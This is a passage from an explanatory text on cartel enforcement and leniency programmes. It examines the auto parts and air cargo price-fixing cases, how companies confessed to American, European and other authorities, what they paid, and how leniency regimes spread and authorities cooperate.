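Prosecutors' best evidence that the threat of prison influences cartels comes from cartels that avoided the United States. Hammond described cartels that fixed prices in Europe, Asia and elsewhere but not in America, even though their members sold there. The members told investigators that they had not wanted to risk prison. Staying out would also have spared them treble damages, though they did not give that as their reason. This is evidence that prison can deter a cartel from extending its price-fixing to a country, but not that people already in a cartel will confess.

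The European Commission receives many confessions even though it cannot imprison anyone. Of the 20 cartel decisions it adopted between 2010 and early 2014, only one was thought to have begun with its own investigation, according to Murray and Tween. In a case over yen interest rates, the first company to confess avoided a fine of €2.5 billion.

Large fines may be enough to make firms confess, even without the threat of prison. Hammond called the EU "a model of success" for authorities that rely on fines, and said in 2004 that its fines were higher than American ones relative to the sales affected. He still argued that adding prison would bring more confessions, other things being equal. The surge in European leniency applications after the Commission improved its offer in 2002 also supports the view that fines are enough. Fines without prison may even make it easier for managers to cooperate,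 as AU Optronics's cooperation with the Commission suggests.

Fear of American prison may also explain why firms seek leniency in Europe. Members of a worldwide cartel can usually be prosecuted in both places, and a firm that confesses in Washington has little reason to risk a fine in Brussels. Stephan's finding that most early European leniency cases had an American counterpart is consistent with this explanation. The rise in European applications after 2002 also coincided with longer American sentences and more foreigners in American prisons, so Europe's improved leniency terms may not fully explain it.

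Cartels that operated only in Europe would provide a cleaner comparison. Stephan's cases without an earlier or parallel American investigation come closest, and most of those cartels had collapsed before anyone confessed. This favours the second reading, but nearly all the evidence comes from cases under the weak 1996 leniency policy, so it does not show whether today's European fines would persuade a firm to report a profitable cartel if its managers had nothing to fear in America.

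More recent figures are also inconclusive. The number of people sent to prison in the Division's cases fell from 30 in 2017 to none in 2021, and Lapenta found that leniency applications across OECD countries fell sharply over the same period. A weaker threat of American prison could have reduced confessions elsewhere. But fewer confessions would also leave the Division with fewer foreign executives to prosecute, because it has historically relied on leniency applicants for most of its larger international investigations. The pandemic also disrupted American courts in 2020 and 2021, which may explain part of the fall in prison sentences.

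## The auto parts cartels: how one case led to dozens

The auto parts investigation began with wire harnesses, the bundled wiring in a car, and spread to seatbelts, radiators, spark plugs, bearings and dozens of other parts. In January 2012, Sharis Pozen, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, called it the largest criminal investigation the Division had ever pursued (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Sharis A. Pozen Speaks at the Briefing*). By May 2018, the Division had convicted 46 companies, most of them Japanese.

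When the Division announced charges against nine auto parts companies in September 2013, Hammond, in *Scott D. Hammond, Assistant Attorney General*, counted more than a dozen separate conspiracies behind the charges. Each had its own products and members, but many suppliers belonged to several. A supplier that was too late to get leniency for one part could therefore still be the first to confess to a conspiracy over another.

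### Rigging a request for quotations

A carmaker buys many of its parts by asking suppliers to bid. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yazaki Corporation* (2012), which sets out the charges against the largest offender in wire harnesses, the carmaker sends suppliers a request for quotations about three years before a new model goes into production. It gives the winner the contract for the life of the model, usually four to six years.

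The conspirators decided which supplier should win the contract for each car model, and then bid accordingly. Carmakers often asked for price cuts later, so the suppliers coordinated their answers too. They used code names and met in private homes or remote places.

In a Canadian case, Yazaki admitted rigging bids for wire harnesses in the 2006 Honda Civic, the 2006 Toyota Corolla and Matrix, and the Honda Ridgeline, according to The Litigator's *Japanese auto-parts maker to pay record $30 million fine for bid-rigging*. The affected sales in Canada came to about US$260 million. Another Japanese supplier, Furukawa Electric, rigged bids for fuse boxes and other electrical boxes in two generations of the Civic, according to *$5M fine for a Japanese supplier of motor vehicle components* from Canada's Competition Bureau.

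This way of buying parts made it easy for suppliers to police an agreement. One supplier won the whole contract for a model, so they would soon know if one of them had undercut the chosen winner. A rigged bid could also bring in money for years. A supplier that won a contract in 2002 for a model launched in 2005 could still be earning from it in 2010.

Logan Robinson, a former general counsel of the parts maker Delphi, told the Los Angeles Times that many Americans in the industry had suspected collusion but had no proof (*Two more Japanese auto parts makers admit to price-fixing scheme*). Thermtrol, an Ohio company that makes wiring components, found that every Japanese supplier quoted it the same price for specialised connectors, and that the price was always too high for Thermtrol to compete. An analyst quoted in Pickler's *Japanese auto suppliers to pay price-fixing fine* estimated that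 price-fixing in wire harnesses alone had cost carmakers hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The first confession and the raids

Sumitomo Electric revealed five wire harness cartels to the European Commission and so avoided a fine of €291.6 million. The four other companies in the case paid a total of €141.8 million. The Commission credited Sumitomo with revealing that the cartels existed, so Sumitomo presumably confessed before the Commission's first inspections, which took place in February 2010.

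The Antitrust Division has not named its own first leniency applicant. Canada's Competition Bureau began investigating in 2009 after a company confessed under its immunity programme, but it did not name that company either (*Thirteenth guilty plea concludes auto parts bid-rigging investigations*, 2018). Sumitomo is a likely candidate in both countries. It is not among the companies that pleaded guilty in Canada, or on the Division's September 2013 list of those it had charged. It also paid $25 million to settle with the American companies that bought wire harnesses directly, while Yazaki paid $212 million (Preti Flaherty, 2018). A leniency applicant's lower damages could explain part of that gap, but so could smaller sales.

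Sumitomo had recently applied too late for full leniency in another market, high-voltage power cables. The Swedish company ABB reported that cartel to the Commission in October 2008, and the Commission began inspections on 28 January 2009. Sumitomo applied for full leniency five days later, according to an EU court judgment on the legal website lagen.nu. In 2014 the Commission fined Sumitomo €2.63 million, according to a company statement carried by Automotive World.

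The wire harness cartels that Sumitomo revealed ended between 2006 and December 2009, the two largest in August and September 2009. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the power cable case led Sumitomo's lawyers to examine its other products, as the memory-chip case may have led Samsung's lawyers to do.

In February 2010, authorities on three continents acted together. The FBI raided the Michigan offices of the Japanese suppliers Yazaki, Denso and Tokai Rika, according to MPR News' *Auto parts price-fixing probe rattles industry* (2014). Investigators in Japan searched Yazaki's main offices. European Sources Online's *Memo* (2010) confirms that Commission officials began inspecting companies in several EU countries on 24 February.

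The raids seem to have frightened suppliers of other parts too. According to later American charges, conspiracies over starter motors, ignition coils, radiators and air conditioning ended in February 2010. But the bearings conspiracy continued until July 2011, and one over anti-vibration rubber until May 2012. Perhaps some managers at those suppliers thought the wiring investigation would never reach them.

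### From Furukawa to 46 companies

The Division filed its first charges in September 2011, against Furukawa and three of its executives. Furukawa pleaded guilty that November and paid $200 million. On 30 January 2012, Yazaki agreed to pay $470 million and Denso $78 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Yazaki Corp., Denso Corp. and Four Yazaki Executives Agree to Plead Guilty*. By then, the investigation covered more than wiring. Yazaki also admitted conspiracies over instrument panels and fuel gauges, and Denso's plea concerned electronic control units and the panels that control a car's heating.

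The U.S. Department of Justice announced the largest group of cases on 26 September 2013, in *Nine Automobile Parts Manufacturers and Two Executives Agree to Plead Guilty*. The nine companies agreed to pay a total of more than $740 million in cases covering more than 30 products. Hitachi's automotive business paid the most, $195 million, followed by Mitsubishi Electric at $190 million. The victims included Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, as well as the American subsidiaries of Japanese carmakers. Americans bought more than 25 million cars containing the parts.

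Published totals differ mainly because the investigation kept growing. The often-repeated count of 34 companies and 52 individuals, for example, dates from 2015 and appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hitachi Automotive Sales Executive Pleads Guilty*. The last dated official total is in the department's *Japanese Auto Parts Company Pleads Guilty to Antitrust Conspiracy Involving Steel Tubes*, from 31 May 2018.

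| Date | Companies | Individuals | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 20 charged | 21 charged | More than $1.6 billion |
| May 2014 | 27 had pleaded guilty or agreed to | 34 charged | More than $2.3 billion |
| 2015 | 34 had pleaded guilty or agreed to | 52 charged | More than $2.4 billion |
| May 2018 | 46 convicted | 32 convicted | More than $2.9 billion |

The number of individuals falls in the last row because it includes only those convicted. Morgan Lewis' *Automotive Parts Investigation Summary*, a law firm's list of the cases, counts 65 individuals whom the Division prosecuted, more than half of whom still had cases pending. It counts 48 companies, two more than the Division, and lists 59 parts, a few of them twice under slightly different names.

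### Why each case exposed others

After a raid, a company's lawyers had to find out what else its managers had done. Yazaki said it had carried out thorough internal investigations, according to Just Auto. The way these companies organised their sales staff probably made this easier. Yazaki had separate units for Toyota and Honda, and Denso had a Toyota sales division, so one manager might sell several parts to the same customer. One senior manager in that division admitted rigging bids for both electronic control units and heater control panels, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Denso Corporation Executives Agree to Plead Guilty for Price Fixing* reports. A lawyer who read such a manager's emails about one part could easily find evidence of bid rigging on another.

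If the lawyers found a second cartel, the company had to assume that its partners were searching too. Suppose a supplier had three partners in a radiator cartel. Before the raids, each partner had a 2% chance of confessing, and the authorities had a 10% chance of finding the cartel themselves. By the earlier formula, the supplier's chance of being caught was about 15%. If the raids raised each partner's chance of confessing to 20%, the supplier's risk rose to about 54%, even if nobody had investigated radiators. That is above the 30% at which confession became cheaper in the basic example. Zhou's European data show the same pattern.

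Companies that pleaded guilty also had to keep cooperating with investigators. Yazaki, Denso and the four Yazaki executives promised to assist the Division's investigation of the whole auto parts industry, including parts their own pleas didn't cover. A separate rule further reduced a company's fine for one cartel if it disclosed another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington Criminal Section* attributes the results to a series of raids and "cascading cooperators".

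Denso benefited from being the first to confess to some of its cartels. It paid $78 million in the United States over control units and heater panels. In Europe, it avoided about €287 million in fines, according to Evertiq, by revealing three cartels in thermal systems, which heat and cool cars and their engines. It did not reveal all the cartels in that case, and for others its fines were only reduced.

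Takata, a Japanese maker of seatbelts and airbags, revealed three of four European cartels in products for Japanese carmakers, and Tokai Rika revealed the fourth, according to European Sources Online. Each was also fined for a cartel it had not been first to report. Takata paid €12.7 million and Tokai Rika €1.8 million, according to Autovista24's *Seat belt and airbag suppliers fined following investigation*. In a later case over parts for Volkswagen and BMW, Takata was again the first to confess and avoided a €195 million fine, while its partners TRW and Autoliv paid €368 million, according to DW. In the United States, a Tokyo seatbelt maker, almost certainly Takata, paid $71.3 million, according to Morgan Lewis's list.

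A company could also be first with one authority and late with another, even for the same part.

| Wire harness supplier | US fine | EU fine | Japanese fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo | No known charge | None | About $27.5 million |
| Yazaki | $470 million, including two other parts | €125.3 million | About $125 million |
| Furukawa | $200 million | €4.0 million | Apparently none |

The Japanese figures come from the European Rubber Journal. The Los Angeles Times reported fines totalling $167.8 million for four companies, but the fines on Yazaki, Sumitomo and a fourth supplier, Fujikura, account for almost all of that. The first company to confess in Japan could also escape a fine, so Furukawa may have been the first to do so there.

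Not every supplier confessed after the raids. At Mitsuba, which made windscreen wipers and small motors, a senior executive in the United States ordered evidence destroyed after learning of the investigation. The company pleaded guilty to obstruction as well as price-fixing. The authorities also discovered some conduct themselves, and Hammond credited Japan's Fair Trade Commission with first detecting some of the conduct behind the September 2013 charges.

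### Why almost all of them pleaded guilty

Pleading guilty did not clearly reduce the fines. Furukawa paid about 24% of its affected American sales, Yazaki about 23% and Hitachi 30%, according to the figures in Morgan Lewis's list. AU Optronics, after losing at trial, paid about 21% of the sales that prosecutors attributed to it, though the comparison is rough because prosecutors did not measure sales in exactly the same way. But Yazaki was paying to avoid the risk of a larger fine at trial. When it agreed to plead guilty, the AU Optronics trial had only just begun, and prosecutors later asked for twice the fine that the judge imposed on that company.

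Most suppliers also had weak grounds for contesting American jurisdiction. They made parts in the United States or shipped them to car factories there, so they could hardly argue that the effect on American commerce was indirect. If they refused to pay, American courts could seize their subsidiaries and factories there.

A trial would have set the parts suppliers against their customers. Buyers from Dell and Hewlett-Packard testified against AU Optronics, and buyers from Toyota or Ford might have testified against the suppliers in Detroit. The suppliers would need those buyers again when the next car model came up for bids. Toyota and Honda both said they had cooperated with the investigators, and Toyota owned nearly 25% of Denso. These ties gave the suppliers a strong reason to settle quickly, although the companies have not said how much the ties mattered.

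Executives had a similar reason to accept prison terms. MPR News reports that several Japanese managers preferred to serve their sentences rather than face travel restrictions that could have ruined their careers. The four Yazaki executives who pleaded guilty had all worked in the company's American offices, in Ohio or Kentucky, near their customers' factories. Other executives stayed in Japan and did not answer the charges.

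A company could do better by fighting the charges if the case against it was less certain. In June 2016, a grand jury indicted Maruyasu, a Japanese maker of steel tubes, along with its American subsidiary and four sales executives. Maruyasu had sold the tubes to carmakers in Japan, and the tubes reached the United States in finished cars. Two years later, Maruyasu pleaded guilty to one charge and paid $12 million, and prosecutors dropped the case against the subsidiary and three of the executives. A spokesperson quoted by PYMNTS said the company had always known that the authorities could not support their broad allegations. Maruyasu had an interest in saying so, but its managers did fare better than Yazaki's.

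### Did Japanese business culture matter?

Some of the companies showed contrition publicly. Yazaki's two most senior executives took a 50% pay cut for three months, and Denso's chairman and president gave up part of their pay. These gestures might suggest that Japanese companies pleaded guilty because their business culture favours apology over confrontation.

The memory-chip and LCD cases count against that explanation, because German, Korean and Taiwanese companies pleaded guilty in them too. In the auto parts cases, so did the Swedish company Autoliv and TRW's German subsidiary. Some Japanese companies also fought their charges. Maruyasu did so for two years, and Nippon Paper did so successfully in the 1990s. Most companies, whatever their nationality, seem to plead guilty once another cartel member has secured leniency and begun to supply evidence.

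Japanese business relationships may explain more about how the cartels formed. Carmakers in Japan often own large stakes in their suppliers, which Robinson thought had created "cozy relationships". Suppliers that met the same few competitors at every bid would also have had many chances to collude. But these conditions also exist outside Japan. The Commission found that the German supplier Leoni had taken part in a wire harness cartel aimed at Renault, and Autoliv and TRW in the cartels aimed at Volkswagen and BMW. In December 2025, it fined Exide and other makers of starter batteries about €72 million, according to EU Reporter (2025). Clarios, another battery maker, had revealed that cartel and paid no fine.

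## The air cargo cartel: one confession, many authorities

The German airline Lufthansa was the first to confess to a single worldwide air cargo cartel, whereas in the auto parts cases several suppliers each confessed first to a different cartel. Lufthansa had to repeat its confession in several jurisdictions because each authority could waive only its own fines. It went to the European Commission in December 2005, and the other airlines fought their European fines until February 2026.

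### Why a surcharge is easy to fix

Airlines sell most of their cargo space to freight forwarders, companies that organise transport for the owners of goods. The basic rate per kilogram varies with the route, the season and the customer, and local sales offices have some freedom to negotiate it. A cartel would struggle to agree on all these rates, but could agree on a surcharge much more easily. The European Commission's *Case AT.39258* (2017), its decision against the airlines, describes the surcharge as a flat amount per kilogram, listed separately on the air waybill, the document for each shipment.

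The airlines also had a ready-made formula for fuel surcharges. In August 1997 their trade association, IATA, adopted a draft plan that tied a surcharge to a fuel price index, where 100 represented the June 1996 price of 53.5 cents a gallon. If the index stayed above 130 (about 70 cents) for two weeks, all members would add the surcharge. They would remove it once the index had stayed below 110 (about 59 cents) for two weeks. The US Department of Transportation rejected the plan in March 2000 and IATA stopped publishing the index, but many airlines set up similar formulas of their own and published them online.

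A published formula didn't guarantee that an airline would follow it. In December 1999, as the index passed 130, an SAS employee emailed several competitors to ask whether they would add a surcharge. Lufthansa replied that it was reluctant to go first but would follow if its big competitors did. Later, airlines made what one of them called "comfort calls" a few days before a change was due, to confirm that the others would go ahead. One airline reported about 40 calls with each of four competitors between 2003 and 2005.

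Each airline was supposed to charge a known amount on every shipment, so a discount was easy to recognise. In October 2005, at a hotel at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport, Air France promised Lufthansa not to cap its fuel surcharge again.

The airlines extended the arrangement to a security surcharge after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They discussed how much to charge, whether to charge by weight or by shipment, and how to justify it to customers. When SAS asked Singapore Airlines in October 2005 to match its surcharge of 15 cents a kilogram, Singapore Airlines replied the next day, "we will harmonize". The airlines also assured one another that they would not pay forwarders a commission for collecting the surcharges, because forwarders could have used commission negotiations to get a discount.

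Some participants knew the legal risk. In 2001 a British Airways employee called Lufthansa's approach to the security surcharge illegal and wrote that British Airways could match it but not signal its own plans. But some governments had encouraged airlines to coordinate. In Hong Kong, for example, the airlines' association applied to the aviation authority for surcharges on its members' behalf. The Commission found that no government had forced the airlines to collude, but it cut every fine by 15% because of this encouragement.

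Customers' losses are hard to estimate. According to the Department of Justice's *British Airways Plc And Korean Air Lines Co. Ltd. Agree To Plead* (2007), British Airways' cargo fuel surcharge rose from 4 cents a kilogram to as much as 72 cents. Fuel prices had also risen, so the cartel cannot account for the whole increase. Some airlines argued that they had offset higher surcharges by cutting their basic rates. The Commission did not have to test this claim, because EU law forbids price-fixing whatever its effect.

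The claim is partly plausible, because the cartel left the basic rate open to competition. The airlines in the Commission's decision also had only about 34% of the world market, compared with more than 80% for the LCD producers. But their share was higher on some routes, and they are unlikely to have kept up these contacts for six years if they gained nothing from the surcharges.

### Lufthansa's decision to confess

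Lufthansa's compliance programme uncovered the cartel, according to the abstract of a study published by PYMNTS. The study relies on interviews with Lufthansa's legal team, which had an interest in crediting the programme. Lufthansa's takeover of Swiss International Air Lines, another cartel member, may also have contributed to the discovery, though only the timing suggests this. Lufthansa announced the purchase in March 2005, and its leniency application that December covered both airlines.

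Lufthansa applied to the Commission at a meeting on 7 December 2005. The Commission had no evidence of the cartel and had not begun to investigate. The cartel was still running, unlike most of those in Stephan's European cases. Lufthansa also had a great deal to lose in Europe. The Commission later calculated that, without leniency, it would have fined Lufthansa €338.3 million and Swiss €12.3 million.

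The date of the American application is less clear. Lufthansa had applied to the Justice Department by September 2006, and the department confirmed in August 2007 that it had conditionally accepted the airline for leniency because it disclosed the cargo cartel. Without the exact date, we cannot tell whether fear of American or of European penalties came first.

Lufthansa's staff kept talking to competitors after the airline applied for leniency in Europe. On 9 February 2006, one of them phoned Air France to check that it would still refuse to pay commission to forwarders. On 14 and 15 February, ten weeks after the application, European Commission inspectors made surprise visits to British Airways, Air France-KLM, Cargolux and SAS. They also searched the Frankfurt offices of several non-European airlines, including Cathay Pacific and Japan Airlines.

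Air France and British Airways argued that Lufthansa had broken the leniency rules by continuing such contacts. The European Commission let Lufthansa keep its leniency, citing only "the particular circumstances of this case". Ending the contacts suddenly could have warned the other airlines before the raids, but the Commission does not give that as the reason in its published decision.

Several members also described Lufthansa as the cartel's leader. Lufthansa still received leniency in Europe because the Commission found no evidence that it had coerced anyone. Being the leader could have mattered under the stricter American rules, but the Justice Department did not discuss Lufthansa's role in its announcement.

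Eleven more airlines applied to the Commission for leniency after the raids. British Airways was the first of them, on 27 February, but its fine fell by only 10%. Martinair, a Dutch airline, applied four days later and received a 50% reduction. The Commission bases these reductions partly on how much an applicant adds to the evidence it already has, so applying early did not guarantee a large reduction.

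### A separate case about passengers

British Airways was also fixing passenger surcharges during the same period. Virgin Atlantic told the Justice Department that the two airlines had coordinated the fuel surcharge on long-haul passenger flights between August 2004 and February 2006. The surcharge on a British Airways return ticket rose from about $10 to nearly $110 over that period. Virgin received conditional leniency for the passenger conspiracy, as Lufthansa did for cargo.

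Britain's Office of Fair Trading fined British Airways the equivalent of $246 million over its dealings with Virgin, according to The Washington Times (2007). That fine did not cover cargo. The American fine of $300 million is harder to divide, because British Airways pleaded guilty to the cargo and Virgin conspiracies together. Korean Air's $300 million fine also covered an agreement on passenger fares between the United States and Korea.

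### What the airlines paid

| Airline | US fine | EU fine set by the Commission | EU fine after the appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa and Swiss | None | None | None |
| British Airways | $300 million, including the passenger case | €104.0 million | €84.5 million |
| Korean Air | $300 million, including passenger fares | None | – |
| Air France and KLM | $350 million | €310.1 million | Unchanged |
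| Cathay Pacific | Part of $154 million shared with Martinair and SAS | €57.1 million | €47.1 million |
| Martinair | Part of the same $154 million | €15.4 million | Unchanged |
| SAS | Part of the same $154 million | €70.2 million | €62.9 million |
| Qantas | $61 million | About €8 million | Did not appeal |

By June 2008, Air France, KLM, Cathay Pacific, Martinair, SAS, Qantas, British Airways and Korean Air had agreed to pay a total of $1.165 billion in fines in the United States. The figures for the first five airlines come from the Department of Justice's *Major International Airlines Agree to Plead Guilty and Pay Criminal Fines Totaling* (2008), and the Qantas figure comes from FreightWaves' *Qantas pays DOJ $61 million after confessing to cargo price-fixing*. Prosecutors also charged executives, including Maria Ullings of Martinair, whom Italy later extradited.

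The Commission also fined Cargolux, Singapore Airlines, Japan Airlines, Air Canada and the Chilean airline LAN, now part of LATAM. Their fines in the 2017 decision came to about €220 million, which the EU courts reduced to about €204 million.

Authorities in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland also took action over air cargo. Even within Europe, one authority could not deal with the whole cartel. An agreement with Switzerland let the Commission punish price-fixing on flights between Switzerland and the EU, but the Commission's decision did not cover flights from Switzerland to Asia or America.

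### Twenty years of proceedings in Europe

On 9 November 2010, the European Commission (2010) fined eleven airlines a total of €799.4 million. Every airline in the decision except Qantas challenged it, including Lufthansa, which had not been fined. Lufthansa may have done so because an official finding that it had broken the law would help its customers sue it.

The EU's General Court annulled the decision in December 2015, wholly for most of the airlines and partly for British Airways and Lufthansa. It found contradictions in the Commission's reasoning that could have made it harder for the airlines to defend themselves. It did not rule on whether the cartel had existed. Competition Policy International (2016) called the outcome surprising, because so many of the airlines had applied for leniency and the ruling cancelled about €790 million in fines. Only Qantas, which had not appealed, remained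 bound by its fine.

The Commission corrected its reasoning and adopted a new decision on 17 March 2017, with fines totalling €776 million. Fines are capped at 10% of a company's turnover, and Martinair's turnover had fallen by almost half since 2009, which probably explains much of the drop.

In February 2017, before the new decision, Air Canada withdrew its leniency application and asked the Commission to remove the application and its supporting documents from the file. The Commission refused, reasoning that a company that volunteers evidence knows the evidence may be used against it. The General Court later agreed that the Commission could use the documents. A leniency applicant therefore takes a risk that it cannot undo, even if a court cancels the decision that its evidence supported.

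In March 2022 the General Court upheld the new fines on Air France, KLM, Martinair, Cargolux and Singapore Airlines, and lowered most of the others. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Cartel on the airfreight market* (2022) explains that Japan Airlines, Cathay Pacific and LATAM escaped liability for flights within Europe because the Commission adopted the new decision more than ten years after the cartel ended. The General Court also found that Air Canada and British Airways had not taken part in the refusal to pay commission.

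The Court of Justice ended the case on 26 February 2026 with thirteen judgments, rejecting every appeal except that of SAS, whose fine it reduced. Some airlines had raised the ten-year limit for the first time on appeal, but according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Airfreight cartel* (2026), they should have raised it before the General Court, which had no duty to do so for them. The judges also confirmed that the effects test accepted in *Intel* let the Commission punish price-fixing on flights into Europe. An airline could be liable even for routes it did not fly, if it knew what the other members were doing there and had contributed to their common aims.

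Air France-KLM expected to pay €368 million, including interest, in March 2026, according to RTTNews' *Air France-KLM To Pay EUR 368 Mln After EU Court Rejects Cargo*. Managers had stopped making the comfort calls at least twenty years earlier. A penalty this late does little to deter a manager who expects to have left the company by then.

### What Lufthansa paid despite leniency

The Justice Department noted that Lufthansa still had to compensate its American victims. In September 2006, seven months after the raids, Lufthansa agreed to pay $85 million to settle US class actions, in a settlement that also covered Swiss, according to Breaking Travel News' *Lufthansa settles price fixing suits*. Paul Gallagher, a lawyer quoted by FlightGlobal, estimated that total damages from all the airlines could be well over $1 billion. He also praised Lufthansa for coming forward and thought this would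 help it rebuild relations with its cargo customers.

European customers sued too. The Loadstar reported that Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, pursued a claim against Lufthansa from 2013 and settled after six years of negotiation. Neither side disclosed the sum, so the full cost of Lufthansa's confession is unknown. The American settlement was much smaller than the European fine Lufthansa avoided, and Lufthansa would probably have faced these claims anyway if another airline had confessed first.

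Lufthansa limited its exposure by applying for leniency in several jurisdictions. When it announced the American settlement, it said it had applied to the United States, the EU and other countries, which it did not name, and had received conditional immunity. In the earlier cost calculation, a firm with leniency from both the United States and the EU would do better to confess if it put its chance of being caught above 24%. If several other countries could fine it a further $250 million in total, that threshold would rise to about 35% with leniency from none of them and fall to about 21% with leniency from all of them.

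A member of a worldwide cartel therefore has to prepare several applications for leniency at once, because confessing in one country may alert a competitor that could still apply first in another. Before deciding where to apply first, the firm may also want to know whether the authorities will share its evidence.

### Whether the fines counted the same harm twice

Suppose a forwarder paid an airline to fly a shipment from New York to Frankfurt. The American charges covered cargo flown to and from the United States, and the Commission counted flights into and out of Europe, so both authorities could punish the airline over the same shipment.

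KLM and Martinair argued that the Commission should leave out flights into Europe when setting fines, because other countries were already fining the airlines for the same conduct. They said that counting those flights would make the fines disproportionate and break *ne bis in idem*, the rule against punishing anyone twice for one offence. The Commission replied that EU courts do not apply this rule to penalties from countries outside the EU. Each country protects its own market, so a US fine doesn't punish the harm done in Europe.

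The Commission did accept that part of the harm probably fell elsewhere. It halved the part of each fine that related to flights between Europe and other countries, except Switzerland. For Lufthansa, this would have lowered the starting amount from €730 million to €398 million, before the 15% reduction for government encouragement. In the example, the Commission in effect counted €500 of the €1,000. The two authorities together would have counted the shipment once if the United States also counted half, or one and a half times if it counted the full price.

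The 50% reduction was a rough solution because it did not depend on what the other country did. An airline received the same discount on flights to a country that never punished the cartel, so part of the harm on those routes may have gone unpunished. No authority was responsible for checking the combined fines from all countries. The Commission's limit of 10% of turnover cut Cargolux's fine from €173.4 million to €94 million before the airline's leniency reduction, but that limit applies only to the Commission's own fines.

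Some overlap may help deter cartels. If a cartel has a one in three chance of being caught, its members will expect to profit unless the penalty is at least three times their gain, so fines that only match the harm would be too low. But this argument supports a high total, and authorities that each set a fine without considering the others will reach the right total only by chance.

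## The spread of leniency programmes and cooperation between authorities

When Rhône-Poulenc confessed to the Antitrust Division in the winter of 1998–99, only a handful of authorities offered leniency. By the time Lufthansa confessed seven years later, about 30 countries did.

### How leniency spread

The European Commission introduced its leniency programme in 1996, three years after the United States reformed its own. Dasgupta and Žaldokas's *Anticollusion Enforcement* lists when each of 63 countries adopted a leniency law. Only six had one by the end of 2000, but more than half did by 2006.

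| By the end of | Countries with a leniency law, out of 63 | Some of the new adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1 | United States |
| 2000 | 6 | South Korea (1997), Britain (1998), Germany, Canada and Brazil (2000) |
| 2004 | 25 | France (2001), Australia (2003), Switzerland and South Africa (2004) |
| 2008 | 42 | Japan (2005), Mexico and Singapore (2006), China (2008) |
| 2012 | 54 | India and Chile (2009), Taiwan (2012) |

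The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now counts leniency programmes in 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in its competition database. Dates and totals depend on what counts as a programme. For example, Dasgupta and Žaldokas date Ireland's programme to 2001, while the OECD treats Ireland as the newest adopter, in 2023.

Switzerland strengthened its competition law after it was embarrassed by its failure to prosecute firms in the vitamins cartel, although opponents in parliament objected that denouncing others was contrary to Swiss legal tradition. Other governments came under foreign pressure. The United States bargained for a stronger antitrust law in Singapore during trade negotiations, and the EU encouraged its members to adopt leniency. Japan adopted leniency even though its main business federation argued that informing on fellow cartel members for a lower penalty was an affront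 to Japanese culture. Within a few years, Japanese suppliers were confessing to cartels in car parts.

### Whether a weak regime at home explains confessions abroad

Perhaps firms confessed abroad because their own governments offered them nothing for doing so. Some countries had once allowed cartels. Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the Nordic countries kept registers of cartels while they were legal, and in Finland 105 of 193 manufacturing industries had at least one registered national cartel between 1950 and 1990. Where cartels were illegal but there was no leniency programme, a member could leave quietly, or confess and hope that officials would be generous.

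| Firm that confessed | Leniency law at home | Confession to a foreign authority |
|---|---|---|
| Rhône-Poulenc (France) | 2001 | Winter 1998–99, United States |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 1997 | Spring 2006, EU |
| Lufthansa (Germany) | 2000 | By September 2006, United States |
| Sumitomo Electric (Japan) | 2005 | Probably by February 2010, EU |

Among the firms that came forward first in these cases, only Rhône-Poulenc had no leniency programme at home. Its partners in the vitamins cartel had none either. Japan had no leniency law in 1998, yet the Japanese firm Eisai did not come forward first. In the LCD case, the four Taiwanese producers had no leniency programme at home, but Samsung, which had one in South Korea, was the firm that confessed.

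The lack of a leniency programme at home is therefore a poor explanation for these confessions. Weak enforcement at home may still have made it less risky to confess abroad, because the firm had less to fear from its own government when the confession became known. A home authority that punished cartels without offering leniency would have made confessing abroad riskier, as the earlier calculation showed.

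### How authorities investigate together

An authority cannot normally send its own officials to search an office in another country, so it depends on the authorities there. When a firm has confessed, a joint investigation usually goes through these steps:

1. The firm applies to each authority and signs waivers, which let the authorities discuss its application with one another. A limited waiver covers timing and procedure, while a full waiver also covers the firm's evidence.
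2. The authorities compare what they know about the products, the dates, the people involved and the places where documents are likely to be.
3. They agree on a date for their raids, as they did in the auto parts case, because a search in one country warns cartel members everywhere else.
4. Each authority then builds its own case under its own law.

The applicant has good reason to sign a waiver for authorities that have granted it leniency, since it must cooperate with them anyway, but equally good reason to refuse one for an authority that could still fine it.

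Authorities can also use mutual legal assistance treaties to ask another country to search premises or question witnesses. These treaties are mainly for criminal cases, so they help the Antitrust Division more than the European Commission, which treats cartels as an administrative offence. A country where price-fixing is not a crime may refuse a request.

The International Competition Network, which competition authorities founded in 2001, publishes advice, including a 2017 checklist for leniency programmes, and gives officials a place to meet. It cannot investigate or punish anyone. Its influence comes from making programmes more alike, so that a firm can use much the same evidence in several countries and is less likely to qualify in one but fail in another.

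Leniency programmes still differ, even between neighbouring countries. Mfundo Ngobese, an investigator at South Africa's competition authority, compared those in southern Africa for Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency… Where Do Things Stand?* (2019). South Africa grants leniency to a ringleader that confesses first, but Botswana excludes a cartel's initiators. A ringleader active in both countries would take a serious risk by confessing in South Africa if officials there might pass its statement to Botswana.

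The EU tried to reduce a similar risk among its own members with a directive that took effect in 2019. As Lapenta explains, a firm that applies to the Commission can also send short summary applications to national authorities. If the Commission decides not to pursue the case, a national authority must let the firm complete its application and treat it as filed on the date of the summary. The firm therefore keeps its place in the queue without preparing many full applications. This system works only within the EU, but an OECD paper has proposed a single marker for worldwide cartels, modelled on international patent applications.

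### What authorities may not share

Without a waiver, authorities usually keep an applicant's statements, and often its identity, to themselves. A 2014 OECD recommendation on exchanging information leaves in place any national rules that protect leniency material. American prosecutors generally need a court's permission to give grand jury evidence to a foreign government. EU law forbids courts to order the disclosure of leniency statements to plaintiffs in damages suits, but it does not bind courts outside the EU, so many international firms prefer to make their statements orally.

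A case in Latin America shows why firms worry about such exchanges. Several investigations into members of the same cartel began after firms applied for leniency and authorities in Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru exchanged information. The secretariat of the Andean Community, a regional trade bloc, then imposed fines using information that Ecuador had obtained from a leniency application.

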